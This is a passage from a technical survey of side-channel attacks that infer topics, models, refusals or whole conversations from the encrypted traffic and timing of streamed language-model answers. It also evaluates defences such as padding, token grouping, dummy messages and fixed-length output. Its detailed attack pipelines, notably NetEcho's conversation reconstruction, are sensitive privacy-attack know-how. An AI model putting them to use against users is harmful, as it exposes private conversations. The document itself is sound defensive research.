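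The only target topic was the law on money laundering, while the comparison questions were about subjects such as rainbows, plant cells and coding courses. Answers about money laundering law probably differ from most answers to those questions in form as well as subject, for instance in their length, lists and warnings. McDonald and Bar Or did not separately test whether the classifier could distinguish money laundering from, say, tax fraud. It may partly have learned to recognise legal questions in general, which would produce many more false alarms among lawyers than among Quora users.

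Other features of the experiment may have made the attack look weaker than it could be. In a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. The experiment also used only single questions, whereas a real user may return to a subject many times, giving the attacker several chances to detect it. McDonald and Bar Or made all the recordings before OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences in the second half of 2025, so the scores do not describe those services today.

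### Attacks in 2026

By autumn 2026 researchers had moved from a single yes-or-no question to harder classification tasks. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) put 60 prompts to each of 10 models 100 times, recording 60,000 conversations. The prompts covered six categories: summaries, programming, mathematics, logic, technical explanations and adversarial requests. They also recorded teams of two to five AI agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. For classification they used a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees.

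| What the observer tries to infer | Choices | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is answering | 10 | 95.7% | 10% |
| Category of the prompt, from the answer's traffic alone | 6 | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| Kind of task a team of agents is doing | 10 | 85–86% | 10% |

The paper's abstract gives higher figures (97.7%, 76.7% and 90.7%), but those in the table come from the detailed experiments. The result for prompt categories is the closest to what Whisper Leak studied. The classifier had never seen the test prompts, and it could not use the size of the user's message. That size alone gave 51.7% accuracy, because prompts for summaries were much longer than the rest. The classifier most often confused programming with mathematics, since both tend to produce long answers in steps. Its 67% accuracy is well above guessing but far below the near-perfect scores for money laundering, which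 suggests that a single distinctive topic is easy to identify.

The traffic revealed the model much more reliably than it revealed the type of prompt. Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that the sizes of bursts, meaning runs of packets in the same direction, supply 3.02 of the 3.32 bits (log₂ 10) needed to identify which of the 10 models is answering. The total size of the answer gave an accuracy of only 23%. Two models built on the same base but trained differently were still easy to tell apart, so the traffic reflects the whole service and not only the model's architecture. With 20 models to choose from, accuracy was still 92%. In a separate test, wrapping each prompt in extra instructions reduced accuracy from 93% to 70%.

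Pouryousef and colleagues ran open models of about 3–15 billion parameters on their own server, although the paper's full title refers to "Cloud LLM Services". They also assumed that the observer knows all the possible answers in advance and can tell where each conversation starts and ends. Each category had only ten prompts, so "programming" covered only a few exercises, such as binary search. The benchmark helps compare attacks under equal conditions, but it does not show how often an attack would succeed against a busy commercial service.

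*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of ways to find unauthorised AI agents on company computers, appeared in November. It reviews this line of work and cautiously concludes that what agents do is "in principle, learnable from the network".

### Streaming from inside an enclave

Running the model in an enclave stops neither kind of attack. Weiss and colleagues gave the network company Cloudflare an early warning of their attack, and Cloudflare named two main conditions for it: the assistant streams its answers, and somebody can capture the traffic between the assistant and the user. Both conditions still hold with an enclave, because the host and the network still carry each encrypted record.

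Pouryousef and colleagues captured their traffic at the first point where an observer could see it, before a real network had added delays. Their accuracy figures therefore describe what a host could infer better than what someone at an internet provider could.

Attestation can make the attacker's preparation easier, because operators often publish the enclave's code so that users can check its fingerprint. If the model is also open, an attacker can run an exact copy of the service and record as many labelled conversations as they like. Training data of this kind raised the success of Weiss and colleagues' attack from 5% to 53%.

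A defense has to change the traffic leaving the enclave, and small changes still leak information. When a server groups its tokens, an attacker can often estimate each group's total length, as *NetEcho* (2025) describes. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) found that even if every token is padded to the same size, message sizes still vary when speculative decoding releases several tokens together. Turning streaming off hides the individual lengths, but the attack in *Time Will Tell* (2024) needs only the total size of the messages and the response time.

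If a confidential evaluation streamed each answer to the evaluator, a model's owner who also runs the machine could more easily test guesses about the questions, because each guess would have to match a whole list of token lengths, not just one total. The owner could also compute the probabilities the model assigns to each next token, whereas Weiss and colleagues had to train a substitute for P(r) because assistants did not reveal those probabilities. *Attestable Audits* avoids this leak by releasing only an aggregate result.

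## Padding and grouping streamed tokens

The server's operator can disguise the sizes, number and timing of streamed messages by adding a random amount of padding to each message, padding every message to one fixed size, putting several tokens in each message, or mixing in dummy messages that carry no text.

| Defence | Size of each message | Number of messages | Timing | Total length of the answer |
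|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Blurs it | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it, slightly blurred |
| One fixed size | Removes it, if every token fits | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it, as a count of tokens |
| Groups of N tokens | Leaves the total for each group | Divides it by about N | Makes it coarser | Leaves it |
| Dummy messages | Mixes real sizes with false ones | Blurs it | Blurs it | Blurs it |

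In a confidential service, the program inside the enclave has to apply the defence before it encrypts the answer.

### Random padding

Cloudflare added random padding to Workers AI, its service for running models, in March 2024, after the warning from Weiss and colleagues. The server already sent each token in a small message with named fields. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes adding a field called "p" that contains a string of random length. Customers did not have to change their own programs.

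The company's example answer begins "portugal is a southern European country located". Its seven messages carry 45, 13, 31, 11, 17, 23 and 43 bytes of text and padding, plus the fixed wrapping. The smallest message contains " southern", one of the two longest tokens, so subtracting a constant from each message's size no longer gives the token lengths.

Other providers followed after McDonald and Bar Or began warning them in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added random text in a field called "obfuscation", Microsoft copied this in Azure, and Mistral used a field called "p". Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

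OpenAI's padding is on by default, but a developer can switch it off to save bandwidth. The documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* suggests doing so "if you trust the network links" to OpenAI's servers. Users of the developer's application cannot easily tell whether padding is on. In an enclave service, the host is on the link, so a customer who distrusts the host should leave padding on.

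Random padding is weak because it averages out. Suppose the server adds between 0 and 31 bytes to each message, with every amount equally likely. The standard deviation for one message is √((32² − 1) / 12), or about 9.2 bytes, which is more than the length of most tokens. Over an answer of 500 tokens, the padding adds 7,750 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 9.2 × √500, or about 206 bytes. If the text has 2,000 bytes, an observer who subtracts 7,750 from the total will usually estimate the text's length to within about 10%. The observer can still get the exact number of tokens by counting the messages.

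Repetition also helps the observer. *Padding Policies for Extension Mechanisms for DNS (EDNS(0))* (Mayrhofer, 2018) advises against random-length padding for encrypted DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, because somebody who sees many messages can infer the original length from the distribution of padded sizes. An evaluation that runs each question repeatedly with a fixed random seed would give the host this opportunity. After 100 repeats, the chance that at least one copy of a given message received no padding is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%, and that copy reveals the token's true length.

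McDonald and Bar Or tested the padding that Microsoft had deployed. They recorded GPT-4o mini on Azure with and without padding and ran LightGBM, a decision-tree classifier, on sizes and times together. Padding reduced the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) only from 97.5% to 92.9%. They attribute the classifier's remaining success to timing and cumulative sizes, which padding individual tokens does not hide.

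The size of the improvement is uncertain. In the main experiment, the same classifier scored 91.3% AUPRC on the same model without padding, which is lower than the padded score here. A different mix of conversations may explain the gap, since AUPRC depends on how common the target topic is in the test data.

### Microsoft's judgement of the remaining risk

Microsoft concluded that the padding on Azure reduces the attack to levels "we consider no longer a practical risk". The paper says only that this is likely under current techniques and that better attacks could change it.

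An AUPRC of 92.9% is compatible with mostly false alarms when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or published no projection for padded traffic, but the unpadded GPT-4o mini on Azure can stand in for it because its best score in the main experiment was 93.4%. With one target among 10,000 other conversations, its projected precision was 2.3% at 10% recall and 0.4% at 50% recall. Models that scored only a few points higher reached 100% precision at 20% recall, so a small difference in AUPRC can determine whether a search of a whole country's traffic is usable or produces mostly false alarms. However, the stand-in's projected precision at 5% recall was 100%, so the attack might still find a few conversations reliably.

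The judgement depends on the topic being rare. A precision of 0.4% at 50% recall corresponds to false alarms on about 1.2% of other conversations. If one conversation in ten concerns the topic, the same classifier has a precision of

0.5 / (0.5 + 9 × 0.012) ≈ 82%.

Someone watching a single law firm, or a host that knows an evaluation covers only a few subjects, is much closer to this case than to the one-in-10,000 case. Microsoft's conclusion is reasonable for mass surveillance of the public, but an operator should not apply it to two organisations that already know what the other does.

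Microsoft also advises worried users to choose a provider with defences, turn streaming off, or use a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN hides the traffic from a local network, but the host still sees it.

### Padding every message to one size

Unlike random padding, a single fixed size leaves nothing to average out, however many times the observer sees the answer.

Mayrhofer uses "fixed-length padding" to mean adding the same number of bytes to every message, which is almost useless because an observer can subtract them. Padding every message to the maximum size, called "maximal-length padding", hides sizes best, but Mayrhofer rejects it for DNS as wasteful. The recommended compromise is to round each message up to a multiple of a block size, 128 bytes for queries and 468 for responses. These values come from a simulation on real traffic that compared how many messages ended up the same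 size with how many bytes the padding added.

For streamed tokens, one fixed size can cost little, because the wrapping around a token is often much larger than the token. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens averaging 4 bytes, and the server sends each token in its own message with 200 bytes of fixed wrapping. Without padding, the answer takes 500 × 204 = 102,000 bytes. Padding the text in each message to P bytes raises the traffic by

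(P − 4) / 204.

| Treatment of each token | Total bytes | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 102,000 | – |
| Padded to 16 bytes | 108,000 | 5.9% |
| Random padding of 0–31 bytes | 109,750 | 7.6% |
| Padded to 128 bytes | 164,000 | 60.8% |

With only 20 bytes of wrapping, padding to 16 bytes would add 50%, and padding to 128 bytes would add more than 500%, so operators should measure their own wrapping first. Padding to 128 bytes in the first case adds 62,000 bytes per answer, or 62 GB per million answers.

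In this example, padding to 16 bytes adds less data than random padding of up to 31 bytes and hides more about token length. It would be no harder to deploy, because a field such as Cloudflare's "p" could hold exactly the number of characters required to bring each token to 16 bytes.

Tokens longer than the limit are still a problem. The word " responsibilities", with its leading space, has 17 bytes. If it is a single token and the server pads it to the next multiple of 16, the observer can see that its message is larger and infer that the token at that position has 17 to 32 bytes. Such tokens are informative because they are rare. If one token in 1,000 is that long, seeing one gives the observer log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information.

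Splitting a long token between two messages keeps the sizes equal, but if both are sent at once, the pair reveals where the long token is. A better method is to send one 16-byte message per token, fill it with as much waiting text as fits, and carry the rest over. The last letter of " responsibilities" is then sent with the next token. Only a long token near the end of the answer can require an extra message. The operator can also set the message size to the length of the longest token in the model's vocabulary, but this increases traffic. If speculative decoding releases several tokens in one message, the message size has to be large enough for the whole group.

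The server also has to measure length at the right point. In Mayrhofer's example, a server pads a 59-byte DNS message to 64 bytes. If the server mistakenly counts a 2-byte length field as well, the smallest possible padding field no longer fits and the message grows to 96 bytes. Token streams have a similar problem because JSON, the usual message format, uses two characters for a line break and may use six for one Chinese character. The server should therefore calculate the padding after converting the text to JSON.

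### Grouping several tokens

Grouping replaces several token lengths with their sum. If a server sends the five tokens of "Try applying some cream." as one group, an observer sees only their total length of 24 bytes, and five positive lengths can add up to 24 in 8,855 ways. Most of those don't correspond to plausible sentences, but the observer no longer has the sequence of lengths that made the reconstruction attack work.

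Unlike padding, grouping saves bandwidth. In the example above, groups of five need 100 messages averaging 220 bytes, or 22,000 bytes, which is 78% less than sending unpadded tokens one at a time. Padding the text of each group to 128 bytes brings the total to 32,800 bytes, still 68% less. An operator who groups tokens can therefore use generous fixed-size padding and still save bandwidth.

Grouping delays output because the first token in a group of N has to wait for the other N − 1. At 50 tokens per second, that wait is 0.08 seconds for a group of 5 and about 1.1 seconds for a group of 55. At the 1.84 tokens per second of the *Attestable Audits* prototype, it would be 2.2 seconds even for a group of 5.

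McDonald and Bar Or simulated grouping by merging consecutive messages in their recordings. Groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, but the attack's score on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why. The attack also worked on services that already grouped tokens. It scored about 99% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens per message, and 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 17.7. Five tokens per message is therefore not a safe threshold in general.

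To hide the number of tokens in a group, a server has to join their text inside a single wrapping and then pad it. *NetEcho* found that DeepSeek's API instead wrapped each token in a group separately, adding about 264 bytes per token. An 804-byte message therefore held three tokens, with 804 − 3 × 264 = 12 bytes of text in total.

### Injecting dummy messages

A dummy message looks real to an eavesdropper, but the user's program discards it after decryption. McDonald and Bar Or prefer this method to fixed-rate sending because it doesn't delay real tokens. In their simulation, dummy messages were sent at random intervals averaging half the usual gap between real messages, with sizes chosen to resemble real ones. Traffic typically grew to two or three times its original volume, which would be 204,000 to 306,000 bytes in the example above.

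The benefit varied widely between models. When the classifier used only sizes, its score on Grok 3 mini fell from 90.0% to 72.1%, but on Gemini 1.5 Flash it rose slightly, from 81.0% to 81.7%. Scores based only on timing mostly fell by 3 to 8 points. Dummy messages also leave the duration of the answer visible unless the server keeps sending them after the last real token.

For each of the three defences, the paper gives a summary result on a version of GPT-4o mini, which it chose because the model was both highly vulnerable and resistant to defences:

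| Defence | Service | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Recorded from the live service |
| Groups of five tokens | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Simulated on recordings |
| Dummy messages | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Simulated on recordings |

The differences between the defences are too small, and the tests too dissimilar, to support a ranking. McDonald and Bar Or did not report testing any combination of the defences.

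In another simulation of dummy messages, *NetEcho* inserted copies of real messages at random positions and had a classifier identify which of ten topics a conversation was about. With 20% more messages, accuracy did not fall noticeably in four of the six tests. With 100% more, accuracy on legal conversations through DeepSeek's API fell from about 94% to 12%, close to guessing. This looks far better than the result in *Whisper Leak*, where the attack survived a similar increase in traffic. The results may differ because an attacker who trains only on traffic without dummies is easily confused by them, while one who trains on defended traffic can learn to allow for them. *NetEcho* does not state which kind of attacker it simulated, so an operator should not rely on the 12%.

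Single defences achieve little partly because sizes, counts and times carry overlapping information. Pouryousef and colleagues did not test padding, but one of their experiments approximates perfect padding. They removed every feature based on packet sizes or byte counts and tried to recognise which of ten tasks a team of AI agents was performing. Accuracy fell from 85–86% to 54–59%, still more than five times the accuracy of random guessing.

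### Where deployed defences stop

Padding protects only the connection it is sent over. Many people use a model through another company's application, which removes the provider's padding and streams the text to the user in its own messages. *NetEcho*, published in October 2025, examined seven common arrangements and found only one with a full defence. For the other six, it trained a classifier to recognise ten topics in medical conversations and ten in legal ones.

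| Arrangement | Defence reaching the user | Topic accuracy, medical / legal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98% / 93% |
| DeepSeek's API | Groups of 1–3 tokens | 94% / 89% |
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own chatbots | Grouping and padding | Not attacked |
| OpenAI's API, with GPT-4o | Groups of about 2 tokens | 73% / 81% |
| Another company's chatbot built on that API | None; the grouping stops at the company | 92% / 89% |
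| A chatbot behind a provider that pads | None; the padding stops at the chatbot's server | 92% / 90% |
| A self-run API with speculative decoding | Groups of varying size | 87% / 86% |

The fully defended chatbots group tokens and pad the result, so an observer sees only a few messages of several thousand bytes each. *NetEcho* treats OpenAI's API as unpadded, although OpenAI introduced padding in August 2025. The GPT-4o results therefore probably describe traffic from before the change.

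A confidential service must therefore keep the padding in place from the enclave to the user's device. If a relay outside the enclave decrypts and repackages the stream, the padding protects it only as far as that relay.

### Recovering whole conversations

The second part of *NetEcho* tries to recover both the prompt and the answer. The attacker first sends thousands of prompts to the application the victim uses and stores each conversation with its traffic. Two neural networks, one for traffic and one for text, learn to give matching outputs for the same conversation. When the attacker captures a victim's traffic, the networks retrieve the stored conversations that match it best.

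A language model on the attacker's machine then writes a likely answer, using the retrieved conversations as examples. At each step, the attack blocks tokens whose lengths don't fit the traffic. If the observed lengths are 5 and 6, for instance, it allows "Hello" followed by " world". When the attacker knows only a group's total length, the attack penalises endings that would give the wrong total.

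Prompts are harder to reconstruct because the server's traffic contains no direct record of their words. A second model, designed for reasoning, receives the reconstructed answer and the retrieved prompts, ordered by similarity, and writes three new guesses at the victim's prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the real application, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and adds the better matches to the collection. This cycle ran three times in the experiments.

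The attacker must be able to capture the traffic, know which application and model the victim uses, have an account there, and have a collection of prompts of the same kind. They also need a local model that splits text into tokens in a similar way. A model's owner who hosts an evaluation would already meet most of these conditions. Attacking 1,200 victim conversations takes about $55 in API fees and 150 hours of GPU time, plus 80 hours to prepare data from a locally run model.

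*NetEcho* reports that the attack recovers about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. The figure is an average of similarity scores for characters, words and meaning, so it does not mean that the attacker learns 70% of a user's secrets. Averaging the published scores across all six arrangements shows how much the later steps add to simple retrieval:

| Text | Retrieved conversations | After the full attack |
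|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 80% | 83% |
| Medical answers | 57% | 66% |
| Legal prompts | 42% | 53% |
| Legal answers | 63% | 83% |
| Average | 60% | 71% |

The retrieved conversations, which belong to other people or to the attacker, already score 60%. Medical prompts score highly because they all follow the same questionnaire format. Retrieval uses the leaked traffic, so some of that 60% comes from the attack, but *NetEcho* doesn't report the score of a randomly chosen conversation, which would show how much. The reported 95% success rate has the same weakness, because it counts any conversation with an average similarity above 50% as a success, and the retrieved text already exceeds that on average in both fields.

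The clearest gain is in legal answers, where wording matters and the attack's reconstructions were often close to the original. The attack also worked on a larger set of 80,000 conversations covering 100 kinds of contract clause, which cost $1,000 to gather. It is therefore a serious threat to specialised applications with predictable prompts, but the experiments do not show that it could reconstruct an arbitrary private conversation.

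None of these recoveries involved traffic that was still properly padded when it reached the user. The attack succeeded when tokens were sent in small groups and when an application had already removed the padding. In a separate simulation, padding left only the number of tokens per step to identify a conversation's topic. Topic recognition then fell to about 11% for GPT-4o, close to guessing, but was still 73% on medical conversations for DeepSeek's chatbot, which generates several tokens per step.

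## Hiding the length of an answer

Even if a server turns streaming off and pads every answer to the same size, the reply time still reveals roughly how many tokens the answer contains, because the model generates them one after another. At 50 tokens per second, a 20-token refusal takes 0.4 seconds and a 220-token explanation takes 4.4 seconds.

A single length can reveal a lot. Lee and colleagues measured this for prompts, using a test set in which identifying one prompt takes 14.29 bits, equivalent to choosing among 20,000 equally likely prompts. Knowing a prompt's length in bytes supplied 8.75 of those bits, leaving the equivalent of a choice among about 47. For prompts longer than 500 bytes, it left little more than a choice between two. The researchers call their estimate an upper bound because real users can write far more prompts than the test set contains.

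### What a token count reveals

In 2024, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie showed in *Time Will Tell* that an answer's token count can reveal facts about it without revealing any of its words. The eavesdropper in their attack knows what task the service performs and measures the response time and the sizes of the encrypted input and output.

Their first target was the language of a translation, which can hint at a user's nationality or ethnicity. Tokenizers split some languages into many more pieces than others, and the same sentence takes up more bytes in some languages. The attack therefore computes two ratios,

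token density = bytes of output / number of output tokens

length ratio = bytes of output / bytes of input,

and compares them with profiles that the attacker has built from 1,000 sentences per language. Given 50 requests from one user translating out of English, the attack named the right language about 80% of the time. With a single request to Tower, one of the three translation models, it succeeded 48% of the time.

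The second target was a classifier that picks one of two classes and then explains its choice. Models often explain one class at greater length. When Google's Gemma 2 compared pairs of arguments, for example, it wrote more after answering "not similar" than after "similar". The attacker guesses the class by comparing the token count with a threshold that rises with the length of the input.

| What the attacker infers | Model | Guessing | From the exact token count | From the response time |
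|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Tower | 11% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Language | M2M100 | 8% | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| Language | MBart50 | 8% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| Class | Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 79.2% | 75.8% |
| Class | GPT-4o | 50% | 86.9% | 74.7% |

The figures for classes come from prompts that made the attack easier. Each prompt contained sample answers, and Zhang and colleagues gave longer explanations to the class that the model already tended to explain at greater length. When the sample explanations were equally long, the attack's success rate on Gemma 2 9B fell to 63–67%. When the sample lengths countered that tendency, the rate fell to 55%, so an operator can remove much of this leak by changing the samples in the prompt.

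The response-time attack works without streaming. For the translation models, a client in Ohio sent requests to a server in Oregon, which handled them one at a time. GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's busy servers, where the correlation between time and token count was only 0.37, compared with at least 0.987 for models on the researchers' machine. The attacker made up for some of this noise by sending test requests every minute to measure the service's current speed. A host would not need test requests, because it can see how busy the machine is.

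### Reading length from shared hardware

In autumn 2026, two teams showed that another customer can time an answer without seeing any network traffic. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, attacked models that keep some of their data in the server's main memory instead of the GPU's. The attacker rents a different GPU in the same server and repeatedly times reads of its own data in main memory. While the victim's model generates an answer, its GPU writes to main memory and slows those reads, so the attacker can estimate the answer's length from how long the slowdown lasts.

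When the researchers set the answer lengths in advance, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of about 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.71–0.80 in a test where the model could end its own answers. These figures cover only runs in which the attack could separate consecutive requests, which was the case in six of nine runs for the three larger models.

The same signal can reveal a refusal if the model refuses briefly. On a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, the attack reached a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, where guessing gives 50%. On the 14-billion-parameter version, it reached 65% and 82% in two runs and failed in a third. The attack was unreliable on Llama 3.1 8B and found nothing on Mistral 7B, which answered most of the forbidden questions at full length.

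The attack also works only if the victim's GPU writes to main memory steadily, at about 2 GB per second or more, and the memory is already busy, although the attacker can create that load. Requests must come one at a time, roughly two seconds or more apart. Song and colleagues did no better than chance against vLLM when it stored its key-value cache in main memory, probably because vLLM wrote in short bursts. A busy commercial service is therefore a much poorer target than a confidential evaluation that keeps part of the model in main memory and sends one question at a time.

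*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. Operators can divide the GPU into isolated slices for different customers, but the slices share a driver, the software that manages the GPU. The attacker makes the driver move the attacker's own data from CPU memory to GPU memory and measures the delay. The delay changes when the driver is also serving the victim, so the attacker can tell when the victim's program starts and shuts down.

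The team tested this on Gemma 3 1B with 20 prompts, processed one at a time. The estimated token count was off by 4.6 on average, but generation was slow. The reported running times imply about 0.32 seconds per token, so 4.6 tokens correspond to about 1.5 seconds. On a server producing 50 tokens per second, the same timing error would amount to about 75 tokens. The attack also relies on the victim's program shutting down after the answer, whereas a production server normally keeps its model loaded.

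NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider them a security issue. It called the leak coarse-grained and said that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, the fast connection inside the module. The researchers replied that their attack does not require customers to share that connection.

Neither team reports a test with confidential GPU mode on. The first attack may fail in that mode, because Song and colleagues found no signal when data passed through a bounce buffer, an intermediate area of memory, and NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* (2025) list bounce buffers for confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. For confidential containers, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* also requires that all GPUs on a machine belong to one confidential virtual machine, which leaves no GPU on that machine for an attacker to rent.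 The GH200 is not among the GPUs that page lists as supported. On the H100, NVIDIA turns off performance counters in confidential mode to hinder side-channel attacks, but neither of these attacks needs them.

### Allowing one length or a few

Fixed-length output makes every answer appear to have the same length, or one of a few allowed lengths. The server pads each answer to the next allowed length and cuts off any answer longer than the maximum.

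Suppose there are k allowed lengths, and an answer gets the i-th with probability pᵢ. Let B be the rounded length and S the secret. Then

I(S; B) = H(B) − H(B | S) ≤ H(B) = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) ≤ log₂ k.

Here H(B) is the observer's uncertainty about B, and H(B | S) is the uncertainty left once the secret is known. The first inequality holds because H(B | S) cannot be negative. The second holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of 1/pᵢ is Σ pᵢ · (1/pᵢ) = k. The rounded length therefore reveals at most log₂ k bits about the secret. If only one length is allowed, it reveals nothing, because log₂ 1 = 0.

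Similarly, if an attacker gets one guess at the secret, seeing the length multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most k, the number of allowed lengths. For each length, the attacker names one secret, and the chance that this secret and this length occur together is at most the probability of the likeliest secret. Adding these chances over all k lengths gives at most k times that probability, which is the chance of guessing correctly without seeing the length. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) uses this one-guess measure for attacks on encryption keys.

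The table shows the overhead for a cap of 1,024 tokens and five equally common answers of 40, 100, 200, 360 and 800 tokens, whose mean length is 300. It assumes that the server generates extra tokens to reach the allowed length.

| Allowed lengths | Mean tokens generated | Cost compared with no padding | Most bits per answer | Bits in this example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, up to 1,024 | 300 | 1.0 | 10 | 2.32 |
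| 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 397 | 1.3 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 256, 512, 1,024 | 461 | 1.5 | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| 256, 1,024 | 563 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 |

With five allowed lengths, padding at most doubles an answer longer than 64 tokens, because each allowed length is twice the one before. Padding can lengthen a shorter answer by a larger factor, but it adds no more than 63 tokens.

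Padding answers to one of five lengths adds little overhead, but in this example it hides nothing. Each of the five answers rounds up to a different length, so the observer can still tell them apart. The same problem can affect any yes-or-no secret. Whether the model refused is at most 1 bit of information, and five lengths can reveal up to 2.32 bits. If refusals are 20 tokens long and other answers are 220, they round up to 64 and 256, and the observer can identify every refusal. An operator who foresees this can raise the smallest length to 256 so that both are padded to the same length, but only padding every answer to a single length also protects distinctions that nobody foresaw.

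Smaller steps between padded lengths add less padding but reveal more about the answer's original length. If each padded length is r times the one before, covering 64 to 1,024 takes about 1 + log 16 / log r lengths. That is five lengths for r = 2 and about 25 for r = 1.12, in which case the padded length can reveal at most 4.6 bits. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* describes Padmé, a padding rule that adds at most 12% to a file or message. Padmé works well for large files whose exact size matters little, but it would not hide whether a model gave a short refusal or a long answer.

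Leaks also add up over many answers, to a limit of n · log₂ k bits for n answers with k allowed lengths. With five allowed lengths, 500 answers could reveal up to 1,161 bits. With one allowed length, the limit is zero for any number of answers. *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019) gives an example in which a program's running times round to two values. An attacker who saw only those times could sort the secrets into two groups, but one who could compare the times for different known inputs could sort them into seven.

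### Padding the message and padding the work

Against a network eavesdropper, the server only needs to pad the message and delay sending it. The program inside the enclave finishes the answer, pads it to a fixed size, and holds it until an answer of the maximum length would have been ready. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that a defence must shape traffic as a whole, because attacks combine sizes with timing and other signals.

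The fixed size must be set in bytes, because two answers with the same number of tokens can contain different amounts of text. If tokens average 4 bytes, a 300-token answer has 1,200 bytes, and padding it to 8,192 bytes adds about 7 GB of data per million answers. The delay is a bigger drawback. At 50 tokens per second, every user waits about 20.5 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for an average answer without padding. The GPU can serve other requests while users wait, so message padding need not reduce the number of answers the service produces.

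Operators can reduce the delay by hiding only one attribute. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much response times would rise if every translation took as long as it would in the language that needs the most tokens. The increase would be 93% on Tower, where Korean needs about twice as many tokens as other languages, but only about 13% on M2M100 and MBart50. This would hide the language but not the length of the original text.

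Holding back a finished message does not hide its length from a host that can see when the GPU stops working on it. Asad and Grunseid explain that in confidential mode, data moves between the CPU and GPU through buffers in shared memory, and the CPU sends the GPU every task over a separate encrypted control channel. Encryption hides the contents of this traffic, but the activity can still show when generation ends. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, warns that a host could learn secrets by timing calls to the GPU through untrusted memory. It recommends making the calls take constant time or adding random noise. Constant time is safer, because a host can average out random noise over many measurements.

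Against such a host, the server also has to pad the work. When the model produces its end-of-answer token, the program notes the position but keeps generating until it reaches the allowed length. It then discards the extra tokens and sends the real answer in a padded message. The extra steps must cause the same GPU calls and data transfers as real ones, or the host can still find where the answer ended. Work padding also protects against the two shared-hardware attacks, because the length of the activity they measure no longer depends on the answer.

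In the example with one allowed length, work padding makes the GPU generate 3.4 times as many tokens. Serving programs normally save capacity by starting a new request as soon as an answer ends, but with work padding each request keeps its place for all 1,024 steps. Processing many requests together makes it harder to isolate one answer, and Song and colleagues' attack could not separate even two simultaneous answers. However, this does not guarantee protection against a host, which can send the enclave one request at a time.

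Neither kind of padding hides the length if the real token count leaves the enclave another way. Most providers charge by the token, so an itemised bill reveals the exact length to whoever receives it. A service that pads its answers should bill for the allowed length or charge a flat fee per answer.

### Long answers and hidden reasoning

A cap cuts off some answers. If the server instead lets a rare long answer run past the cap, an observer can distinguish that answer by its length. When one answer in 100 exceeds the cap, seeing one that does gives the observer log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A user who asks the model to continue a cut-off answer reveals much the same thing with a second request. The server must therefore enforce the cap and put any notice of the cutoff inside the encrypted message.

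Asking the model to write to a set length does not stop the attack. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a "60-word explanation" on three of the most vulnerable tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.9% on GPT-4o but rose slightly on Gemma 2 9B, from 79.3% to 80.3%. Such a request can still reduce the number of answers that reach the cap.

Choosing a cap is harder for current models because many of them reason at length before they answer. Providers usually hide this reasoning or show only a summary, but the reasoning tokens still take time to generate. They also count towards the bill and the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process (*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, 2025), and often make up most of the cost (*CoIn*, 2025). In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a model assessing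 human rights cases used on average 1,700–3,500 hidden tokens, depending on the prompt, and 1,000–1,300 visible ones. A cap of 1,024 tokens on the visible answer would leave most of the generation time unprotected.

The length of the reasoning also depends on the question. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models tend to use more reasoning tokens on questions that take people longer, after allowing for the length of the question. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) found that misleading information in a prompt led to longer responses than helpful or irrelevant information. The host of an evaluation could use these lengths to guess which questions are hard and which contain misleading information.

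The allowed length therefore has to cover reasoning and answer together. If the server streams the answer, the wait before the first visible token reveals the length of the reasoning, so the server should hold the answer back until the full time has passed. The server also needs to limit reasoning separately and make the model begin its answer when it reaches that limit. Otherwise the model could use all its tokens reasoning about a hard question and return nothing. One limit may not suit every model. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave many models a graduate economics exam, found that some returned no hidden reasoning tokens while others returned many thousands.

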